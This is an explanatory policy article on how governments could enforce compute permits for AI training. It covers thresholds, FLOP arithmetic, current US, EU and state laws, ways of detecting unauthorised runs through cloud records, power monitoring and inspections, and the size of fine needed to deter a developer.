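# Enforcing compute permits for AI developers: fines, stop orders and cancelled applications

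## What is a compute permit, and what counts as unauthorised use?

A compute permit is official permission that a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) must obtain before it runs a very large computation, usually to train a new model, or before it releases the finished model. Governments already run permit systems for nuclear reactors, banks and new medicines. AI permits are still mostly proposals. Bills in the US Congress would create them, and legal scholars have described how they could work, but as of December 2026 no law in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to get permission to train a model. Enforcement means detecting when someone goes ahead without a permit or ignores its terms, and responding by ordering the work to stop, imposing a fine, or refusing or withdrawing permission.

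Unlike a nuclear reactor, which inspectors can visit in a building everyone can see, a training run takes place on chips in a data centre that may be in another country and may serve many customers at once. Much of the difficulty in enforcing permits is therefore working out what a regulator can do when it cannot physically reach the machines.

### What the law would measure

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, distinguish two meanings of "compute": the hardware that AI systems run on, and the amount of processing a particular task uses. Legal thresholds count the amount of processing in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare the compute used for a model to the distance a car has travelled. In that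 comparison, FLOP per second is the car's speed. People easily confuse the total with the speed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of rules for advanced AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, defines the unit in the American thresholds as operations per second, although the thresholds count total operations.

A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially changes one. Training a new model starts with random values for its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and adjusts them as huge quantities of data pass through the model. For language models, the data come in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. Deployment means making the model available to people outside the developer. Internal use is the developer's own use of the model, such as having it write the company's software.

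Lawmakers focused on training compute partly because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Pistillo and colleagues add that a developer can estimate the amount before a run and an outsider can verify it afterwards. Large runs are also expensive and hard to hide. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes sites with thousands of leading AI chips, which many developers rent from companies such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon because they do not own enough themselves. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, would have covered a newly trained model only if the compute had cost more than $100 million. Few firms can spend that much, so a threshold this high excludes universities and small companies.

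Compute is only a proxy for risk. It misses some risks, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given capability. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want a threshold to serve as a filter that identifies which models need a closer look.

### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model with a rule of thumb:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

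For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce its output. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more. Take a model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP

With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 threshold in several laws. A developer near the threshold can therefore choose whether to cross it, and a regulator that knows the parameter and token counts can check the developer's claim with a simple calculation. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the estimate. Later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning (in which the model produces attempts and the training procedure rewards the good ones), must be counted separately.

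The run in the example would occupy 30,000 chips for a little over three months. This assumes each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip.

### Which laws use which threshold

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first one, at 10^26, in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. EU law now uses 10^25, while California and New York use 10^26 (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026). Two unenacted federal bills also use these figures. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) uses 10^26. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, uses 10^25, according to The Standard's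 *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | Status, December 2026 | Main consequence of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Notice to the European Commission; duties to assess and reduce risk |
| California Senate Bill 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Incident reports; large developers publish a safety framework |
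| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Transparency and incident reports; large developers also register |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked January 2025 | Reports to the federal government |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 | Bill | Federal testing programme |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 | Bill, in committee | Development pause, then permits |

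The tenfold gap matters less than it seems, because European authorities can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, as CSIS points out. The counting rules matter a good deal. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, New York's total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or material modification by the developer. A company therefore cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one project into a base run and later upgrades. The New York definition also covers anyone who has begun training and intends to use that much compute, even if they have not yet reached the threshold.

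### Permit, notification, registration, liability

Under a permit rule, a developer must wait for the agency's answer before starting work. None of the enacted laws in the table requires this. A notification only informs the authority, and the sender can carry on. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a developer has two weeks to tell the Commission that its model has reached 10^25 FLOP or will reach it. Registration puts a company on an official list, so the regulator knows whom to watch. New York will require registration of frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It will also require a transparency report before or at deployment, but the developer can publish the report and proceed without waiting for approval.

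Under a liability rule, a developer acts at its own risk, and a court makes it pay after the event if someone suffers harm. Smith attributes the interest in permits to the worry that some advanced systems could cause harm too severe to address only afterwards.

These distinctions decide what a regulator has to prove. In a liability case, somebody must show harm and trace it to the model. The agency in a permit case must show that the run took place, exceeded the threshold and was not covered by a valid permit, even if the model was harmless. This makes a permit much easier to enforce in principle, if the agency can detect the run.

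### Permission to train and permission to deploy

Smith divides the making of an advanced model into hardware, training and deployment, and argues that a government could require a licence (his word for a permit) for each. In his example, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model there and a third before offering the model to customers. He also considers a single licence covering the whole process, and a licence required only for deployment but available only to developers that trained the model safely.

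Requiring a permit only for deployment is simpler, but it does not cover risks that arise before a developer applies to release a model. Smith gives the example of a rival state stealing a model from a poorly secured computing cluster before that point. Internal use is a second, more awkward gap. A developer with permission to train a model could finish it and then use it inside the company for months without deploying it. Neither the training permit nor the deployment permit would cover that period unless the training permit set conditions on internal use or the law required separate permission for it. New York's law requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use, but it does not require them to get permission first.

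### What would count as a violation

Unauthorised compute use means training, deployment or internal use without a required permit, beyond its terms, or against an order. The ways of breaking a permit law differ enough to need separate names. The examples are invented:

- No permit: a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and never applies.
- Exceeding the permitted amount: a permit allows 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the developer lets the run continue to 4 × 10^26.
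- Breaching a condition: a permit demands safety tests every month during training, and the developer skips two of them.
- A false statement in an application: the developer promises to train in a secured facility when it has already rented ordinary cloud capacity.
- Deploying before approval: a developer with a training permit opens the model to customers while its deployment application is still pending.
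- Disobeying an order: the regulator halts a run after a security breach, and the developer restarts it overnight.

A false statement on the form counts as unauthorised use, even though the developer may not have used any compute when it signs. The regulator has reason to withdraw a permit obtained by deceit, and the run is then no longer authorised.

Most of these violations involve a developer that has already filed plans with the regulator, named its data centres and obtained a permit it does not want to lose. A company that never applied has provided no such information, so the regulator may not know it exists. It also has no application or permit that the regulator could threaten to cancel.

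### Does anyone require a compute permit today?

The United States does not require compute permits for AI developers. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (October 2026) found no single comprehensive federal law on the development or deployment of AI. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard. The federal government does test models before release, but CSIS describes this testing as voluntary. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes state laws in California, New York and Illinois as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

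The EU relies on notification, as described above. China comes closer to a permit for deployment, since providers of public generative AI services there must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms before launch. That duty depends on the kind of service and its public reach, regardless of how much compute went into the model. No other country is known to have adopted a permit for training compute itself, though there is less evidence from outside the US and the EU.

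The closest thing to a compute permit is a US export control, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security that has been in force since 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the requirement covers remote access for training models that then go to these companies.

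The rule measures computing capacity, whereas a compute permit would measure the total computation used. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a rating of how much work chips can do at once. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* cites a TechCrunch calculation that this is about 750 H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule therefore covers clusters far too small for a leading training run, but only when the customer has a nationality the rule restricts. An American company training in the United States needs no licence under it, whatever the size of the run.

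Even this may exceed the Bureau's powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and that it had supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought it needed one.

### Administrative enforcement and prosecution

Administrative enforcement means the agency itself imposes the sanction. It typically investigates, tells the company what it believes went wrong, considers the reply and issues a decision, which the company can challenge in court. The decision may be a stop order (a binding instruction to stop or restrict an activity), a civil penalty (a fine that does not require a criminal conviction) or the withdrawal of a permit.

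In a prosecution, the state must prove the act and usually the defendant's state of mind beyond reasonable doubt, and the sentence can be prison. The Sanders-Casar bill would use both administrative enforcement and prosecution. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, a new federal department could order a dangerous system disconnected and companies could lose their authorisation, while individuals who recklessly broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison.

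A civil lawsuit, in which a government lawyer asks a court to impose the penalty, falls between the two. American agencies sometimes have to sue even when they would rather decide the case themselves. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people have a right to a jury trial when the securities regulator seeks to fine them for fraud. It is unsettled how far that reasoning would extend to fines for training without a permit.

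The main advantage of administrative enforcement is speed. The example run above lasts a little over three months, and a criminal case can easily take longer than that to reach trial. An agency can issue a stop order, or a court can grant an urgent injunction, while the run is still under way.

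## How would a regulator find out about unauthorised compute use?

An agency can stop a training run only if it learns of the run before it ends. The information could come from the developer, the company that rents out the chips, sales and electricity records, inspectors, or an employee. These sources provide different information. For example, a sales record may identify the owner of 30,000 chips but not how the owner uses them. To prove that someone broke a training permit, the agency has to establish who did the computing, that it was training, and how many operations it took.

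### What developers report

A developer's own report is the cheapest source and may be the most exact, because it can include the parameter and token counts the agency uses to calculate total compute. A permit application would also give inspectors a location and dates to compare with what they find.

A developer that never applied for a permit reports nothing, and one that has exceeded its permitted compute has a reason to underreport. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. Current law still relies almost entirely on self-reporting. The notifications under the EU AI Act and the reports that California and New York require all come from the developer.

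For about fifteen months the United States also had a federal reporting duty. Executive Order 14110 covered training runs above 10^26 FLOP and large groups of connected chips, or clusters. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), companies had to report the existence and location of any cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had fast links between its machines. This limit was high enough to exclude the cluster in the previous section's example, which has 30,000 H100 chips, each rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second, for a total of 3 × 10^19. Its owner would have had to report a run above 10^26 FLOP but not the cluster itself, so the government would have had no independent list that included the cluster.

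### Know-your-customer rules

Many developers rent their chips, so another company knows the computing is taking place. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government use this knowledge by adopting rules like those that make banks verify their clients' identities and report suspicious ones. When a customer's use passed a threshold, the cloud company would have to check the customer's identity, keep records, look for fraud, and report anyone who matches a profile that the government considers high-risk. Egan and Heim want the threshold set in total operations, because providers can calculate these from the chip-hours they already bill for. The government would revise the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

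Heim and colleagues describe two roles for a compute provider. It can keep records of its customers and their compute use, and hand them over when the law requires it. It can also verify whether a customer's activity matches what the customer has declared. If a developer declares that it is training five small models, for example, the provider would look at which machines are exchanging data, and would alert the regulator if all of them seemed to be working on one large model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an earlier check, in which the developer notifies its government before a large training run and the provider confirms the notification before granting access to the chips.

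A determined developer can get around identity checks by faking names, billing addresses and internet addresses, or by renting through a shell company. But so few customers need tens of thousands of chips that a provider could afford to investigate each of them. Heim and colleagues suggest copying the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's ultimate owners.

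The United States does not appear to have such a scheme in force. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer and report large training runs by foreigners. The department does not appear to have finalised it, and the executive order behind the reporting requirement is no longer in force. The rule would not have covered an American developer renting from an American provider in any case. At most, the export rule of November 2026 gives some providers a reason to find out where their customers have their headquarters.

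### What providers can learn without reading the customer's data

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and studied the privacy policies of several more. They found that most of what a regulator would want is already in the providers' hands:

| Type of data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card | Yes | Much of it |
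| Billing data | Chips requested, hours used | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably by slowing the work down |
| Machine measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, probably by slowing the work down |
| Content | Code, training data | No | Does not arise |

Billing data are enough for a first estimate of total compute. The example run needs

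10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8.3 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 96 days,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A provider does this calculation backwards. It takes the chip-days on the invoice and multiplies them by the number of seconds in a day and by the speed it thinks the chips achieved.

The result depends heavily on that last figure. Heim and colleagues estimate that a 10^26 run would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, or 5.4 million chip-days. This assumes, in effect, that each chip delivers about half as much useful work as in the example here. On that assumption, a customer who rented 2.9 million chip-days performed only about 5 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold. An invoice therefore cannot settle a case near the threshold, but it is much more useful for ruling customers out. Even at the full rated speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, with no pauses, an H100 customer needs about 1.2 million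 chip-days to reach 10^26. Arithmetic with shorter, 8-bit numbers runs about twice as fast and would halve this figure. Very few customers rent that much, and a provider can ignore the rest.

For those few, the provider can take actual measurements. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have executed, and the flow of data to and from a chip's memory gives a second estimate. These measurements cover everything the chips did, including failed experiments and work for other models, so they still give only an upper limit for any one training run. Traffic between machines helps narrow the estimate, since machines that constantly exchange data are probably working on the same job.

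A developer could also divide a run between providers. If it trained for 32 days with each of three cloud companies, moving the partly trained model from one to the next, each company would bill for about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Banks call the same tactic "structuring" when a client splits a large payment into small ones to avoid a report. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record the rate of computing as well as the total, because a customer who uses 30,000 chips at once is operating at the scale of a very large run even if the rental is short. But providers would have to share information about their customers to calculate the run's total compute. Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on how competitors can do this without breaching antitrust law.

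### Telling training from inference

A customer with 30,000 chips may be training a model, or may be running a finished one for millions of users, which is called inference. Heim and colleagues list several signs a provider could use to tell the difference. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate for weeks. Its machines exchange data in regular patterns but send little to the outside world. A model that serves the public constantly exchanges data with its users, and its load is likely to rise and fall with demand. Training also takes about three times as much computing per token as inference.

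Earlier tests sorted AI workloads by type with about 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues thought even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, because each false alarm could mean reporting an innocent customer to the authorities.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports better results, using nine basic measurements, including power, temperature and memory use, recorded once a second on nine types of Nvidia chip. None of these measurements reveals the customer's code or data. Over 1,404 runs, the software separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. If this rate held for a provider with 1,000 large inference customers, about 30 of them would be wrongly suspected. That is too many if suspicion leads straight to a stop order, but tolerable if the next step is a telephone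 call.

They then tried to evade their own detector with 20 types of disguise, such as mixing small amounts of training into ordinary inference. The hardest attacks to catch came from someone who knew exactly how the detector worked. The detector caught between 43% and 87% of these when the particular attack was new to it. It caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips. This is encouraging, since a run of 10^26 FLOP needs thousands of chips, but the largest machine in the test had only eight.

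Most training on a large cloud is lawful, so after recognising a training run, the provider still has to estimate the total compute used, and the regulator has to check whether the customer holds a permit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as methods change. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because the model does inference whenever it produces attempts at a task.

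A regulator can't learn from any of this whether a developer met the conditions of its permit, such as running safety tests every month. Providers could find out only by looking at the developer's code and data, which Heim and colleagues consider unacceptable. They suggest that developers might prove they complied by using "confidential computing", in which a protected part of the chip certifies which program ran without revealing anything else. When they wrote in 2024, nobody had fully tested this for large training runs.

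### When the developer owns the data centre

All of this assumes that the developer and the provider are different companies, but Google and Meta have their own data centres. If a company like this trains a model without a permit, there is no invoice, and no outside firm sees that it is using 30,000 chips. Egan and Heim leave the treatment of in-house computing for further research. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to it, so that a company could not escape them by calling its use internal. But the company that broke the rule would still keep the records and decide whether to report itself.

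The measurements are also less trustworthy when the operator owns the machine. A renter has limited control over it, but an owner controls all the software that reads the chip's sensors and could replace the real readings with a recording of innocent work. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold only if the operator cannot do this, and today's chips give a regulator no guarantee of that.

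Cloud providers are not always independent of the developers that rent compute from them. Microsoft has been a close partner of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have been close partners of Anthropic. A provider that depends on one large customer for much of its business has a commercial reason not to examine that customer's compute use too closely.

### Chip sales, electricity and satellite images

Outside the data centre, a regulator can start with chip sales. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, so their sales records cover most of the world's supply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce an international AI agreement, cites the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the other 4.5 million are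 also traceable, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If those chips were about as fast as H100s, they could equip more than 30 sites of the size in the example.

A regulator that knows who owns the chips may still not know where they are. Epoch AI located the data centres that house only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities and a government could find more. Chips can also change owners after the first sale, and sales records don't show how anyone uses them.

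The site itself is easier to find. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, 30,000 chips draw about 42 megawatts, roughly the average use of 35,000 American homes. Unless the site has its own generators, an electricity company has to plan for the connection and will know about it for as long as it lasts.

A data centre turns the power it draws into heat, and the equipment needed to cool it can be seen from above. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a data centre with 10,000 H100s, drawing about 10 megawatts, fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers normally found on much larger buildings. They cite an experiment in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. The sample was small, so 10 megawatts is only a rough guide to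 what such searches can detect. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like that of a supermarket or hotel, and a site with 100 chips fits into a shipping container.

A developer could stay below that limit by using fewer chips, but training would take longer. With 3,000 chips, drawing about 4 megawatts, the example run would take more than two and a half years, and the model might well be out of date before it was finished. A developer could instead link several small sites, although sending data between them slows the training. It could also hide a large site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, a range that includes the number used in the example run.

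Finding the building does not tell the regulator what is happening inside. The same 42 megawatts could power a chatbot, a permitted run, several small runs that need no permit, or something other than AI. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use as much as 500 megawatts, and smelters and paper mills also draw power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that there were probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide in 2023. Satellite images and electricity records can give a regulator a list of places to check, but they cannot show that anyone has broken a permit rule.

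### Power meters that the operator does not control

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tried to close this gap by measuring electricity more finely. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Because the probe belongs to the inspector, the operator cannot fake its readings with software. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings, on models that were not in the detector's training data. They also tested four disguises, which slowed training by between 28% and 69%. The detector caught three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth, which inserts brief updates to a small part of the model between stretches of inference, went undetected more often until they added a rule to detect the dip in power when the chip updates the model.

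The inspector needs access to the hardware to fit such a probe, and a site with 30,000 chips would need many. A single meter where the electricity enters the building would be far more practical. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether this could work in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In a large training run, all the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm that inference lacks. A meter taking two readings a second can detect this rhythm. In their simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

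An operator can disguise the rhythm of training by making some steps much longer than others. The most effective version hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale trials, the disguise also meant that training took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result, which would extend the 96-day example to between six months and a year on the same chips.

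Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, so these figures are best treated as a reason to test the idea properly. The meter also responds to other loads with a rhythm similar to that of training.

Permit holders have already declared what they will do, so a regulator could also check whether their chips are doing something else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of one chip during declared work and then flagged anything that looked different. The method works without examples of forbidden training, and it caught at least 99.9% of the recordings that contained such training. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is negligible for one chip, but if every chip in the example site had a monitor with the same error rate, inspectors would face about 3,400 false alarms an hour.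 They would have to monitor a sample of chips or find a way to combine the signals.

The check is also only as reliable as the original recording. When Kimpson added about a minute and a half of training to the half-hour of recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether and gave no sign that it was failing. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

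### Inspections and subpoenas

An agency eventually has to ask questions or go inside to find out what a building is for. It could use a subpoena, which is a binding demand for documents or testimony, to obtain contracts for chips, internal emails about a planned model, and the logs that show which jobs ran on which machines. Inspectors can count the chips, install meters, and talk to the engineers. Koopmanschap and Barten list further methods from proposals for international agreements, such as short-notice visits, tamper-proof cameras, and rerunning parts of a declared training job to see whether the results match.

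These powers produce the strongest evidence, but an agency needs a reason to use them on a particular company. They can also be slow. A company that challenges a subpoena in court could easily use up much of the 96 days, and an owner who expects a visit can delete logs or stop the run.

American agencies have such powers only where a statute grants them, and there is no federal permit law for AI training. The closest recent proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Congress has not enacted it. The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws that meet several conditions, including federal approval of AI products before release. It would let the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas, require written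 answers, carry out inspections, and make future permits depend on compliance.

These powers would be used to check the building ban and quarterly public reports. The reports would cover matters such as each data centre's energy and water use, emissions, noise, finances and wages, but not which models a company trained there or how much compute it used. The example site would count as an AI data centre under the bill, and its report would show high electricity costs. But if the building already existed and the owner did not upgrade it, a training run of 10^26 FLOP there would not violate the bill. A permit law could use the same powers if it also required developers to keep records of their training runs for inspectors to examine.

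### Employees who report violations

Employees can tell a regulator what the company is training and whether it means to break the rules, which are the hardest things to learn from outside. An engineer may know about a training run weeks before it starts. If she reports the parameter and token counts, the regulator can estimate the total compute without access to the machines. She may also know about violations that don't show up in power use, such as a skipped safety test.

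The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistle-blower protection among its four ways of verifying what developers do, alongside audits and technical checks. Without protection, an employee who reports a violation risks losing her job and perhaps being sued for revealing trade secrets. Some proposals would add a financial reward. But a regulator cannot count on anyone reporting a violation. Small projects employ few people, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, and in a large company many engineers see only their own part of the work and may not know what the permit allows.

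A report from one employee could be mistaken or malicious, but the agency can check it against other records before acting. If the employee says that a run on 30,000 chips began on 1 March, the electricity company's data should show whether the site was drawing tens of megawatts from about that date, and the agency can subpoena the job logs to find out what the chips were doing.

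## How large must a fine be to deter an unauthorised run?

A fine deters a developer only if breaking the rule costs more, on average, than it brings in. The economist Gary Becker put this reasoning into mathematical form in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), which treats offenders as people who weigh what they stand to gain against the punishment they can expect. For a company that cares only about its average result, a fine deters if

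p × F > G

where p is the probability that the regulator catches the company and makes it pay, F is the fine, and G is the company's gain from the violation.

A company's gain from an unauthorised run is the difference between what it gets by breaking the rule and what it would have got by obeying it, so the gain depends on how the regulator would have decided an application. A company that would have received its permit three months later gains a three-month head start and saves the cost of applying. If the regulator would have refused the permit, the company gains everything it earns from the model.

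The probability that a company pays the fine is lower than the chance of detection, because the regulator also has to prove the violation and collect the money. Delay also makes the fine smaller in practice, because the company can invest the money until the fine is due. If it earns 10% a year on its capital, it can cover a $1 billion fine due in five years by setting aside about $620 million today.

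Dividing both sides by p shows that the fine must exceed G ÷ p. A regulator that catches one offender in ten therefore needs a fine of more than ten times the gain. Becker pointed out that a government could save on policing by catching few offenders and fining them heavily, but this works only if offenders can pay the fines.

### A run worth $500 million

Suppose an unauthorised run is worth $500 million to the developer and lasts 96 days, like the example in the previous section. If the regulator has a 50% chance of detecting the run and enforcing a fine, a single fine would have to exceed $1 billion to deter the developer.

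Legislators often set fines by the day instead:

| Daily fine | Total for 96 days | Expected cost (half the total) | Gain from the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $96 million | $48 million | $500 million |
| $10 million | $960 million | $480 million | $500 million |

At $1 million a day, the developer would treat the fine as a minor business expense. The fine would have to be about $10.4 million a day to cancel out the gain from the run, so even $10 million a day would fall slightly short.

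These totals assume that the regulator can charge for all 96 days, including those before it knew about the run. If the fine starts only at detection, the developer owes much less. If the regulator discovers the run on day 48 and the developer carries on to the end, it owes $480 million at $10 million a day. The developer had a one-in-two chance of being caught this way, so the expected fine when it started was $240 million. If it stops on day 48, it owes almost nothing but loses the finished model. If the regulator discovers the run after day 96, there are no days left to charge for.

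A daily fine that starts at detection mostly affects whether the developer finishes the run. If a half-trained model is worth nothing, a fine of $10 million a day would make the developer stop only if it had more than 50 days left, because the fines would then exceed the $500 million it stands to gain by finishing. At $1 million a day, it would finish even if the regulator caught it on the first day. A permit law should therefore count the days from the start of the violation, and the regulator would need billing records or job logs to prove when the violation began.

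### When a larger fine does not help

A company can't pay more than it has. If a developer has $200 million in assets, a fine of $1 billion deters it no more than one of $200 million. If it has a one-in-two chance of having to pay, the developer's expected cost never rises above $100 million. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. A rich company could exploit this by setting up a subsidiary that rents chips and owns almost nothing, unless the law makes the parent company liable too.

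A fine also leaves the developer with the model and what its engineers learned from the run. If the company has published the model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies. This matters most where the model is dangerous, because paying a fine afterwards would not reverse the harm. New York's law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

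The gain from an unauthorised run can grow when developers are racing each other. If a three-month lead were worth $5 billion, the fine in the example would have to exceed $10 billion. The regulator would have trouble estimating the value of a lead, and the company's founders may believe it is much higher. A developer that suspects its rivals of training without permits may also fear losing its place in the market if it obeys the law, which adds to what it expects to gain by training without one.

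Finally, the people who decide to start the run may not be the ones who pay the fine. A fine reduces the value of the company's shares, but a manager whose bonus depends on an early launch may still be better off. This is one reason some proposals would make individual managers liable.

Better detection helps with some of these problems. If the chance of catching the developer in the example rose from 50% to 90%, a fine of about $560 million would be enough to deter it. More companies could pay that, and a legislature might be more willing to approve it.

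### How large are the fines in current laws and bills?

Existing and proposed fines punish violations other than training without a permit, such as missing safety reports or false statements, but they show how large a fine legislators have been willing to set.

| Law or bill | Amount | Charged per | Who imposes it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Share of turnover | European Commission | In force; fining power since 2 August 2026 |
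| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million | Violation | Court, in a suit by the attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Violation | Court, in a suit by the attorney general | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Up to $3 million | Violation | Court, in a suit by the attorney general | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
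| New York RAISE Act 2.0 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Day | New York authorities | Bill |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | At least $1 million | Day | Not specified | Bill |

The three state laws are similar, but developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final version in March 2026, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the version signed in December 2025, describes enforcement by the attorney general, as in California.

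New York has since opened its online registration portal, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade news site, reports that the state may take action against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how. Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. According to a legal guide to the law on Mondaq, developers must also send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks every three months or on an agreed schedule. The guide also says that only the attorney general can sue under the law.

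None of these state fines would deter the example run. If the run counted as one violation, the highest possible fine would be $3 million, so the expected cost would be $1.5 million, against a gain of $500 million. A state could try to treat each missed report or false statement as a separate violation, but it would need more than 330 violations to reach $1 billion in fines.

The RAISE Act 2.0 bill would impose daily fines. PYMNTS, a business news site, calculates that a repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days. At that rate, the fine would reach $288 million over 96 days, still far below the $1 billion needed in the example. The bill would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. This would include well-funded companies with too little revenue to meet the current law's $500 million threshold. A senior officer would have to certify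 the company's filings, making it harder for managers to claim ignorance.

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the U.S. Congress in September 2025. The bill would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and model parameters on request, and would bar them from deploying a model unless they complied. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The fine would apply to each day of the violation, so it could cover days before detection. But the bill does not require permission to train, and at the minimum fine, the expected cost of a 96-day violation would be only $48 million. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

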